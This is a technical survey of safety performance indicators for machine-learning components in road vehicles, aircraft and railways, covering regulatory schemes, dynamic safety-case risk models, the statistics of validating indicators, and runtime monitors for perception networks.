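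Commission Regulation 1078/2012 requires train operators and infrastructure managers in the EU to monitor whether their safety management works, using indicators that can reveal deviations early. If the results are unacceptable, the company has to draw up an action plan. The European standard EN 50126 also makes performance monitoring a phase in the life cycle of a railway system. But the regulation and EN 50126 don't prescribe a leading indicator for a learned component, and neither do the railway standards for safety cases (EN 50129) and software (EN 50716). A railway could therefore meet its monitoring duty by tracking late maintenance and staff training, even if its obstacle detector was getting steadily worse.

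### Who sets the thresholds and who acts on them

The schemes differ more in legal force than in who makes the decisions. In most, the company that builds or operates the system also sets the threshold.

| Scheme | Status | Who sets thresholds | Who sees the data | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (road) | Voluntary | Developer | Developer and its assessors | Root-cause analysis, then a restriction or a fix |
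| Perren and colleagues (road, UK) | Recommendation | Manufacturer at first, perhaps the regulator later | Manufacturer and regulator; the public sees pooled figures | New requirements or changes to the approval |
| EU type approval (road) | Binding | No numerical limits for leading indicators; the regulation lists reportable events | Manufacturer and approval authority | A report; the authority can demand corrective action |
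| EASA concept paper (air) | Binding only through conditions for a particular project | Applicant, subject to EASA's acceptance | Applicant and EASA | Correction by the applicant |
| FAA safety management rules (air) | Binding, not specific to AI | Company | Company, with FAA oversight | Corrective action by the company |
| EU monitoring regulation (rail) | Binding, not specific to AI | Railway company | Company, with oversight by the national safety authority | An action plan |

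Letting the company set the thresholds makes technical sense because nobody else knows the system and its ODD as well. But the company also has a reason to set them leniently, since a breach may mean taking vehicles off the road. Perren and colleagues would have the regulator demand detailed evidence for each threshold. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the regulator has little basis for disputing the company's figure while nobody knows how strongly an indicator is related to harm.

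Aviation and rail have a stronger tradition of acting on early warnings, but most of their binding duties concern the organisation as a whole. The proposals for road vehicles include more indicators for the system and its behaviour, but most of these are still voluntary. EASA's concept paper comes closest to combining the two approaches. It includes thresholds for the component, which an authority can make a condition of approval.

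## Safety-case models that convert indicator readings into risk

A company can justify an indicator's threshold only if it can explain how a change in the reading affects the chance of harm. Some engineers include this explanation in the safety case as a model that recalculates accident risk whenever new readings arrive.

A conventional safety case is a static document that engineers write to obtain approval, and it records what they expect the system to achieve in service. According to Ratiu and colleagues, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case in 2015 to keep the argument valid throughout a system's life. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) distinguishes two speeds of updating. During a taxi run or a flight, software estimates the immediate risk and may stop the aircraft. Between runs, engineers use the accumulated data to revise their estimate of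 the long-term risk and, if necessary, the safety case. An indicator that covers a fleet over several months belongs to this slower process.

### Linking an indicator to a barrier

UL 4600 requires engineers to attach indicators to claims. A breach shows that the claim is false, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. To estimate that increase, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also attaches indicators to barriers, the safeguards that prevent a fault from leading to an accident.

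Engineers arrange the barriers in a bow-tie diagram, with threats that can start a chain of events on the left, the hazard they lead to in the middle, and the accidents that may follow on the right. Each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it does its job in the stated conditions. Engineers can calculate the probability of each accident from the probabilities of the threats and the integrities of the barriers. If an indicator counts a barrier's failures, they can use the count to update the barrier's integrity and recalculate the risk.

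Engineers can use safety indicators at several levels of the same system. For an aircraft that uses a camera to help it land, Denney and colleagues count short landings per 10,000 landings at the top level. Further down, they count final approaches in which the altitude or the sink rate is below the required value. At the bottom, they measure how well the network's bounding boxes overlap with the correct ones in test data.

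### The taxiing example

Denney and Pai's main example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and whether it is pointing in the right direction, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind. It may stray from the centreline because the controller malfunctions or because the camera cannot see the markings. A barrier called perception failover must disengage the network when it errs. If the aircraft still strays beyond the permitted distance, emergency braking is meant to stop it before it runs off the side of the runway.

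Suppose perception failover works in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai use these results to model its integrity with a beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability. The two parameters are the numbers of successes and failures, so the distribution is Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 24/32 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075. To be conservative, they add one standard deviation to the mean, which gives 0.825, and set the alarm threshold at 2 failures in 10 operations.

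To get more traffic through the runway, the operator then lets the aircraft stray farther before the system disengages the network. Denney and Pai insist that the indicator must keep counting failures by the original definition. An operator that relaxed the definition along with the barrier would hide the effect of the change. By the original definition, there are 4 failures in the next 10 operations, and the update is simple addition:

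Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42 ≈ 0.714.

The same four failures also raise the estimated probability of obscured markings, because the markings must have been obscured from the camera each time. Earlier data put this probability at 10 in 200, or 5%. Four more cases in 10 operations raise it to 14 in 210, or 6.7%. With both changes, the calculated probability of an overrun rises from the approved baseline of 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, a risk ratio of 1.49.

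Obscured markings have become 1.33 times as likely and the barrier fails 1.14 times as often, so an overrun caused by obscured markings is 1.52 times as likely. The total risk of an overrun rises slightly less, probably because the risk from a faulty controller has not changed.

Aviation also sorts risks into broad categories by severity and probability. The overrun stays in category 4D ("low"), so an operator who looked only at the category would miss that the risk had risen by half.

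The operator next lets the aircraft stray farther before emergency braking starts. Denney and Pai assume that operating data now put the integrity of emergency braking at about 0.96. This raises the probability of an overrun to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Stage | Integrity of perception failover | Probability of an overrun | Ratio to the baseline | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.75 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 4D, low |
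| Network disengaged later | 0.714 | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 | 4D, low |
| Emergency braking also later | 0.714 | about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15 | 4C, medium |

Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, which is the increase over the middle row. Their definition uses the increase over the baseline, which is 15.

The estimate can rise this far without an accident. Even at the highest rate in the table, there would be a 79% chance of no overrun in 1,000 taxi operations under these conditions. To detect such practical drift, Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and fitting a trend line. Its slope shows how fast the risk is changing.

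### Checking the example

Denney and Pai assumed these figures to show how the method works, rather than taking them from aircraft data. The figures also conflict with the safety target in the same example.

The target is at most one overrun per million taxi operations across all conditions. If 10% of operations take place on a wet runway at dusk, Denney and Pai allow one overrun per 100,000 of those operations, which leaves no allowance for the other 90%. The approved baseline is 1.6 overruns per 100,000, so the aircraft exceeds the limit before the operator has relaxed anything. The rate is 2.4 times the limit after the first change and 24 times the limit after the second. Denney and Pai instead assume the baseline meets the target and report a violation only once the category has changed.

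The difference would affect what the operator does. Under the decision rules that Denney and colleagues presented in 2023, the operator can either improve the barriers or accept the risk if a rise stays below the target, but must stop operating if it goes above the target. The aircraft should therefore stop after the first change if the numerical limit is used, but Denney and Pai write that this change "may be acceptably safe" when judged by the category.

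The alarm threshold of more than 2 failures in 10 operations is not much better. If perception failover still worked as well as in the tests, with an integrity of 0.75, the alarm would go off 47% of the time. If the integrity had fallen to 0.6, it would go off 83% of the time. Even the 4 failures in the example are weak evidence of a decline, since 4 or more would occur 22% of the time even if the barrier had not changed.

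The camera lost the markings in four of the 10 operations, which is the more surprising observation. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of four or more losses would be about 1 in 1,000. An engineer should therefore suspect not only that the barrier has weakened but also that the assumption about runway markings is wrong. Yet the model raises its estimate of the rate only to 6.7%, because the earlier data count as 200 operations and the new data as 10.

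The calculation also leaves out most of the uncertainty. Beta(30, 12) is compatible with integrities between about 0.57 and 0.84, so the barrier may fail in 16% to 43% of cases. Denney and Pai's prototype software passes on only the mean, 0.714, so the final probability of an overrun looks far more exact than it is. They plan to carry the full distributions through the calculation.

### Penalising a violation at once

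The Beta update, like CUBICS, never discounts old evidence. If the tests had produced 2,400 successes in 3,200 attempts, the same 4 failures in 10 operations would have lowered the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.7495.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* therefore departs deliberately from Bayesian updating. Subjective logic describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. After r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it, they are

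belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no observations at all, the uncertainty is 1.

The method's test case is a network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. For each camera frame, a monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number present within a certain distance. If the network misses at least half of them, the frame counts as an SPI violation. The monitor evaluates windows of ten frames. With 8 good frames and 2 violations, belief is 8/12 ≈ 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are 2/12 ≈ 0.17 each. Ten good frames would give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief.

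The software then updates the claim about the detector in two steps. It first adds the evidence from the window to the existing evidence, much as in the taxiing example. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the window. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) had developed this kind of operation for defeaters, which are doubts that may overturn part of a safety argument.

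The second step makes a large difference. In design-time tests, the network found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956. Adding the window with 2 violations would lower it by less than 0.001. But if the software also moves a sixth of the belief to disbelief, to match the window's disbelief of 2/12, belief drops to about 0.80. (In the experiment, the claim began with some extra uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.)

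With such a penalty, belief no longer estimates how often the detector works. Ten consecutive windows with 2 violations each would reduce belief to about 0.16, even though the violation rate stayed at 20%. An operator can use this number as an alarm, but should not enter it into a bow-tie diagram as the integrity of a barrier.

The experiment used the CARLA driving simulator. When the network missed several cones in one scene, probably because other cones hid them from the camera, belief in the claim fell at once and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. Uncertainty stayed fairly high in a short night scene because the monitor had collected little evidence. The update rule therefore behaved as intended. The experiment did not test whether drops in belief come before dangerous failures, or how often they would be false alarms.

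The monitor could count the missed cones only because the simulator supplied the ground truth, which a road vehicle lacks. A car could compare its early detections with what it saw from close up a few seconds later, but the penalty would then arrive only after the car had reached the cones. The proposal also suggests reacting only once a drop in confidence has persisted for some time, so that operators do not keep switching back and forth. This is sensible, but it delays the reaction that the penalty was meant to speed up.

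### What the models take for granted

The strength of these models is that they link risk estimates consistently to indicator readings. If emergency braking gets worse, every risk estimate that depends on it changes, and an engineer can trace the change back to the reading that caused it. Denney and Pai's prototype shows each indicator in green or red beside the relevant part of the safety case. The risk ratio also stays correct if the analysis underestimates the baseline and the current risk by the same factor. Denney and Pai regard such ratios as a step towards answering doubts about calculations for very rare events. They have yet to explore conservative Bayesian inference, which makes cautious assumptions where prior knowledge is incomplete.

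Counting violations is useful only if a breached threshold bears on the claim. Suppose the cone detector misses 2 of 5 cones in every frame. Its recall has fallen from 96% to 60%, but the monitor records a violation only when the detector misses at least half the cones, so it would record none and confidence in the detector would keep rising. A lower threshold would catch this case but would also trigger more often when a single distant cone is hard to see.

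Both models also count uneventful operation as success. In the cone monitor, a frame without cones counts as good, so confidence in the car's ability to detect cones rises steadily on an empty motorway. In the taxiing example, every operation without a recorded failure counts as a successful disengagement, whether or not the network needed disengaging.

This inconsistency affects the risk ratio of 1.49. If the markings were obscured in only four of the ten operations, the barrier was not needed in the other six and failed all four times it was needed. Its integrity is then 24/36, or 0.667, and the risk ratio is roughly 1.7. If the barrier did succeed six times, the markings were presumably obscured in all ten operations, and the ratio is about 2.1. A count of demands (occasions when the barrier was needed) would show which ratio is correct.

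The subjective-logic method assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when ten frames may cover only a second of driving. One badly placed cone can cause errors in several windows in a row, and the software would penalise the detector for each as if it were a new mistake. The Beta update also assumes that operations are independent and have a constant chance of success, an assumption that Herd and colleagues consider rarely adequate for learned components.

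Finally, the tests must represent actual operation. Denney and Pai state this condition and rely on the original safety case to justify it. But the 32 tests in their example took place before the operator relaxed the barrier, so the estimate of 0.714 averages results from two different settings. The ten operations with the new setting give an estimated integrity of 0.6. Ten operations are too few to rely on, and the older tests do not make up for the small sample because they concern a system that is no longer in use.

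In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025), Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues object more generally that a number does not show how well-founded it is, and that calculations with it lose this information altogether. They propose rating each claim as true, false or uncertain. If the justification for a step in the argument is not established, the conclusion is uncertain, even if the supporting evidence looks good. In their example, a crack-detection network matches human experts on a set of photographs. The experts might find more cracks if they inspected the structure itself, so the claim that the network is as good as an expert remains uncertain.

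For the taxiing aircraft, this rule would make the claim about perception failover uncertain as soon as the operator changed the setting, because nobody had tested the barrier in its new form. That describes the evidence more fairly than 0.714 does. But the label "uncertain" would not help an operator decide how urgent the problem is, since it could apply both to a risk that has risen by half and to one that has risen fifteenfold. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the approach on real cases.

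### Indicators that check other indicators

Ratiu and colleagues look for operational evidence that a set of indicators is not working. They treat the use of SPIs as a separate argument that the company has chosen suitable indicators, analyses violations in time and responds effectively. They list eleven challenges to this argument. For example, a safety case may be too large to cover with indicators, an indicator may miss many violations of the claim it monitors, and engineers may not find the cause of a violation in time.

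They propose eight meta-SPIs to detect such problems:

| What the meta-SPI detects | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level SPI was violated | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A high-level SPI is violated, but no lower-level one was | The lower-level indicators predict too little |
| The same SPI is violated again before the analysis of the last violation is finished | The safety team cannot keep up |
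| Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Violations continue, but correlations and other data offer no explanation | The analysis, or the choice of indicators, is inadequate |
| Violations continue after a response | The response was ineffective |
| High-level violations remain a surprise after an update of the SPIs | The new indicators are no better |
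| Violations continue after the company has restricted operation | The restrictions are too weak |

In the taxiing example, the first meta-SPI would flag an overrun that occurred while perception failover and emergency braking were both within their thresholds. This is a useful check on the safety case, but it is a lagging indicator because it registers only after an overrun, which at the baseline rate occurs about once in 62,500 operations.

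The second can work much sooner. If the high-level violation is exceeding the permitted distance from the centreline, the example's figures imply that it happens in about 4 of 1,000 operations at the baseline. After each such event, an airline could check whether an indicator for one of the barriers had given a warning. After a few dozen events, it could roughly estimate how often its indicators warn of them, even if no aircraft had left the runway.

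A company can satisfy both checks with indicators that are far too sensitive. If some low-level SPI is violated somewhere in the fleet every day, then every loss follows a violation, and the first two meta-SPIs never detect anything. The third might reveal the resulting backlog of analyses, but only if the company investigates each violation properly. To make the checks meaningful, engineers would have to specify which low-level violations count as a warning of which loss and how far in advance they must occur, and also count the violations that were not followed by a loss. Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of meta-SPIs as incomplete and leave its validation to future work.

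## How many failures it takes to validate an indicator

A company needs accidents to test whether an indicator warns of them, and a well-run airline, railway or robotaxi service has very few. Engineers have long faced the easier problem of showing by testing that a system fails less often than a given limit, and even that is impractical when the limit is very low.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system gets through n trials without failing. If each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

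(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If p were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

A modest target is easy to test in this way. Pai's runway-sign detector is allowed to miss a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, so 15,000 operations without a missed sign would be enough to show that it meets the target. An airline with 500 taxi operations a day could collect them in a month. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

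The limit engineers quote most often for civil aviation is one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. To demonstrate it, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Such a strict limit is defensible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those 30 years would supply only about a thirtieth of the hours needed to demonstrate the limit.

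IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, its strictest level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined several ways to shorten the test.

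One way to shorten testing is to run the software faster than in real life. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so running it faster saves little time. Somebody also has to check whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

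Another approach is to extrapolate from how quickly engineers find and remove bugs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

If redundant versions of a program fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Feasible experiments can refute this independence but cannot confirm it at very low failure rates. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Now suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint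 failure rate a thousandfold. This also limits any indicator that counts disagreements between sensors, because testing cannot show that the sensors will almost never make the same mistake.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, rely on redundancy for driverless freight trains. Their limit for missed obstacles is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would take 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate directly. They pair a neural network with conventional image processing and report an obstacle as soon as either detects one. They propose to test each method separately, check statistically that the two are independent, and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. With three such pairs, the calculated rate is below the limit.

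This takes far less effort than 30 million hours of operation, but the result depends on the check that the two channels are independent. If both use cameras, the same fog affects both, and the design relies on the sensors to detect that their images are degraded.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer revises an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of a further s hours without one at t/(t + s). That gives even odds on another t hours, so 1,000 hours without a failure justify 95% confidence in only about the next 53. An observer who concludes after those 1,000 hours that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it from the start.

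Perren and colleagues' estimate for British roads resembles an earlier and better-known one from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

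By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, roughly the smaller distance. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, gives a national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

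Waymo's mileage does not show that it has passed Kalra and Paddock's test. The company does not report deaths separately, so the mileage cannot be treated as free of them. It also considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. The national average is also a poor benchmark for a service that drives mostly on city streets.

### Why an indicator needs even more data

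Engineers can put a limit on a failure rate without a single failure. But a record without failures contains no information about an indicator's sensitivity, because there was nothing to warn of. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, they need approximately

n = 1.96² · s(1 − s) / m²

accidents. For a sensitivity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, n is 62. With a margin of 0.05, it is 246.

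At 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, it would take about 5.2 billion miles of driving to see 62 fatal crashes. That rate is close to the American road death rate in 2024. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, because one crash can kill several people, so the true distance would be somewhat longer.

If a system fails exactly as often as its limit allows, collecting 62 failures takes about 21 times as long as the zero-failure test, however rare the failures are.

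| Event | Assumed rate | Failure-free exposure for the 95% limit | Exposure for 62 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed runway sign (Pai's limit) | 2 per 10,000 taxi operations | 15,000 operations | 310,000 operations |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo's rate) | 0.67 per million miles | 4.5 million miles | 93 million miles |
| Fatal road crash | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles | 5.2 billion miles |
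| Missed obstacle (Gleirscher and colleagues' limit) | 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 620 million hours |
| Catastrophic failure in an aircraft | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 62 billion hours |

Validating an indicator takes longer for a safer fleet. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction that leaves only about three. At that rate, the company would have to drive 5.6 billion miles to record 62 such crashes, so its indicators are about as hard to validate against serious crashes as an average driver's would be against fatal ones.

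A handful of accidents is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If an alarm came before 4 of 5 accidents, the estimate is again 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99, so the indicator could detect nearly all accidents in advance or miss most of them.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an indicator with a high sensitivity can be hard to use. Suppose a car has one incident in 10,000 weeks of operation, and an indicator gives an alarm in 90% of the weeks with an incident and in 1% of the others. A million vehicle-weeks then contain 100 incidents, and alarms precede 90 of them. But there are also 9,999 false alarms, so the precision is

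90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%.

In a fleet of 1,000 cars, engineers would receive about ten false alarms a week and one correct alarm every 11 weeks, and the correct alarm would look just like the false ones.

The alarm is still informative, since an incident is 89 times as likely in a week with an alarm as in an average week. Its usefulness depends on how burdensome the response is. If engineers only have to clean a camera, preventing one collision may justify a hundred unnecessary cleanings. Taking a car off the road for a week each time would be much harder to justify.

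For half the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 quiet weeks. By the zero-failure bound, the company could confirm this with 33,000 quiet vehicle-weeks without a false alarm, which its fleet accumulates in about eight months. Measuring sensitivity, or how often the indicator warns of an incident, takes much longer. Engineers need 35 incidents to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points, which would take the same fleet almost seven years.

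### Why the evidence does not simply accumulate

A company that waited long enough might still not learn how good its indicator is, because acting on a correct warning can prevent the accident that would have confirmed it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 accidents without intervention, an alarm precedes 80 of them, and the operator prevents 60 of those 80. Of the 40 accidents that still happen, only 20 followed an alarm, so the recorded sensitivity is 50% instead of the true 80%. The 60 alarms that helped prevent accidents look like false alarms because no accident followed them. If the operator prevented every accident that had a warning, the indicator would appear to have a sensitivity of zero.

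To avoid this, engineers can record a new indicator for a while without acting on it. That is defensible while they have no idea whether the indicator works. Once they have reason to think its alarms are accurate, they cannot let a car keep driving after an alarm to see what happens.

They can also estimate what would have happened without the response. Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this after a test driver takes control, by working out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. This recovers some of the lost evidence, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how the car and everyone around it would have behaved.

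Software updates also make earlier mileage less useful as evidence, as LaCelle and Hill (2021) warn in *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every month covers about 17 million miles with each version. At Waymo's rate, it would have about 12 crashes with an injury over that distance. That is too few to estimate an indicator's sensitivity with any confidence, and the count restarts with each new version.

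Companies can pool data from several versions, as Waymo does in its comparison with human drivers, noting that dividing the miles by release would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for estimating a service's average effect over several years, but less suitable for an indicator based on a network's confidence scores, because retraining can change those scores even when the network makes the same number of mistakes. A threshold that separated safe from dangerous driving before retraining may be far too low afterwards.

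Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can make a system worse by introducing a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm this fault could do. They see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure due to the fix. Engineers who respond to an alarm by changing the software therefore lose some of their earlier evidence when they most need to know whether the change helped.

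The third difficulty arises when a company chooses its indicator after the accidents. Suppose engineers have four accidents to study and 50 signals in the vehicle logs. They try each signal with five thresholds and four time windows, which makes 1,000 candidate indicators. Even if all the candidates are useless and each is in alarm 10% of the time, the chance that a given one was in alarm before at least three of the four accidents is

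4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037.

Among 1,000 candidates, the engineers should expect three or four such matches. Each would seem to have a sensitivity of at least 75%, and an engineer could probably find a plausible reason for that signal to matter.

Four new accidents would rule out nearly all the false matches if the engineers had set the signals, thresholds and windows beforehand. But a safe fleet may take years to have four more accidents, and by then the software will have changed.

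### Using what engineers already know

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the amount of operation needed by giving credit for earlier evidence, and it assumes the worst wherever that evidence leaves a gap. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers a single claim by an expert. Suppose the expert is 95% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The claim does not cover the remaining 5%, so a cautious assessor assigns that probability to a system that always fails. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.051, or about 50 times the expert's figure.

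Operation without failures soon rules out a system that always fails. What remains is the possibility that the failure rate is only slightly too high. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car's rate of fatal accidents is at most a tenth of the human rate, taken here as 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief lies just above the human rate. After d miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

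9 · e^(0.9 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × d).

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 76 million miles. Without the initial belief, reaching that confidence would take 275 million miles. But if the engineers could claim only that the car is no worse than a human driver, the miles would not raise the odds in the worst case, because the exponent would be zero.

The same reasoning reduces the evidence needed by less for an indicator. Without earlier evidence, 14 accidents, each preceded by an alarm, are enough to show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 0.8, since 0.8¹⁴ is less than 0.05. If engineers start out 80% confident that the sensitivity is at least 0.95, they need 10 such accidents.

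The initial 80% is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 80% this way, a company would need three earlier indicators with a proven sensitivity of at least 0.95, and proving each one would have required its own set of accidents.

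### Using more frequent events

Engineers can also test an indicator against events that are more common than serious accidents, such as minor crashes. They first check whether the indicator's alarms precede these events, and then how often the events lead to serious harm. At Waymo's rate, observing 62 crashes with any injury takes 93 million miles, about a third of the distance the company has already driven.

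But these crashes may have different causes from the serious ones. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. If another driver ran into the back of a stationary robotaxi, monitoring the robotaxi's pedestrian detector could not have predicted the crash. Including such crashes would make a good indicator look less predictive than it is.

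Close calls can also overstate an indicator's sensitivity to fatal crashes. Suppose an indicator warns of 80% of the close calls in which a car detects a pedestrian late. If half of all fatal crashes involve pedestrians whom the car never detects, and the indicator does not react to those cases, its sensitivity to fatal crashes is only 40%. This would not show up in the recorded close calls. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from close calls to collisions, but only to collisions that develop in the same way.

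Precision is also much higher when measured against frequent events. The indicator with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 48% if the event occurs once in 100 vehicle-weeks, but only 0.9% if it occurs once in 10,000. A company that reports the higher figure has not shown that half its alarms precede serious accidents.

### Using old recordings and simulated accidents

Backtesting means calculating a new indicator from recordings made before past accidents. Engineers get results at once, and nobody could have acted on the indicator's alarms, since they did not exist at the time. If the company kept the raw sensor data, engineers can also run the current software on it, which reduces the problem of updates. They can estimate the false-alarm rate from recordings of uneventful driving, if the company kept more than the minutes around each crash.

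The number of accidents stays the same, however. Even if an indicator had given an alarm before all three of Waymo's serious crashes, the 95% lower limit for its sensitivity would be only 37%. Engineers can also adjust an indicator until it matches every accident in the archive, so backtesting makes chance matches more likely unless they set some accidents aside for a final check.

Accelerated simulation is the only one of these methods that produces more accidents. Engineers make dangerous situations far more common than in real traffic, then correct the crash rate for this. If cars cut in dangerously once per million miles on the road but once per 100 miles in simulation, each simulated crash that follows a cut-in counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the correct crash rate if engineers know how often each situation occurs in reality.

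Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to create such situations. To make training feasible, they removed uneventful moments from the data so that the network learned only from safety-critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving. At the highest rate, a test requiring 5.2 billion miles would require 52,000.

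That would be enough to test an indicator of dangerous driving behaviour, such as a short time to collision, but it may not help test an indicator for a pedestrian detector. If the simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every road user, the simulation will produce no missed pedestrians and no warnings from the detector's monitor. Engineers would have to simulate fog, glare and dirt on the lens as the camera would record them, and know how often each occurs on the road.

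## Tests of component monitors on recorded data

Detectors make errors far more often than vehicles have accidents, so engineers with labelled recordings can find out within days whether a monitor raises an alarm when the detector is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 2,212 runway images, of which the detector got about 447 wrong. If the images are independent, that is enough errors to measure a monitor's sensitivity, the share of detector errors on which it raises an alarm, to within five percentage points. The test does not measure sensitivity to accidents.

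### Signals that need no ground truth

**Distance from the training data.** Engineers run the training images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal feature z. For a new image, the monitor calculates

d² = Σ ((zⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

and raises an alarm if d exceeds, for example, the value that 99% of the training images stayed below. The Mahalanobis distance, a common refinement, also allows for correlations between features. A simpler monitor looks only at the image. Dario and colleagues measure its brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are), and reject the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training set.

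**Predictive uncertainty.** Most detectors attach a confidence score to each output, but Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence. Engineers can calibrate the score on labelled data, so that about 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Other monitors use ensembles or dropout. One for drones runs the network ten times with dropout and gives each pixel and category the score

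S = μ + 3σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten results. If a pixel's score for "road" averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.06, S is 0.28. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor treats the pixel as possibly road, even though the average alone would have ruled that out.

**Disagreement between sensors or models.** Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, compare the objects that a camera and a lidar report:

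1. Calculate a region of interest around the car from its speed and steering angle.
2. Discard all objects outside this region.
3. Match a camera object with a lidar object if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough.
4. Raise an alarm if an object still has no match when its time limit expires.

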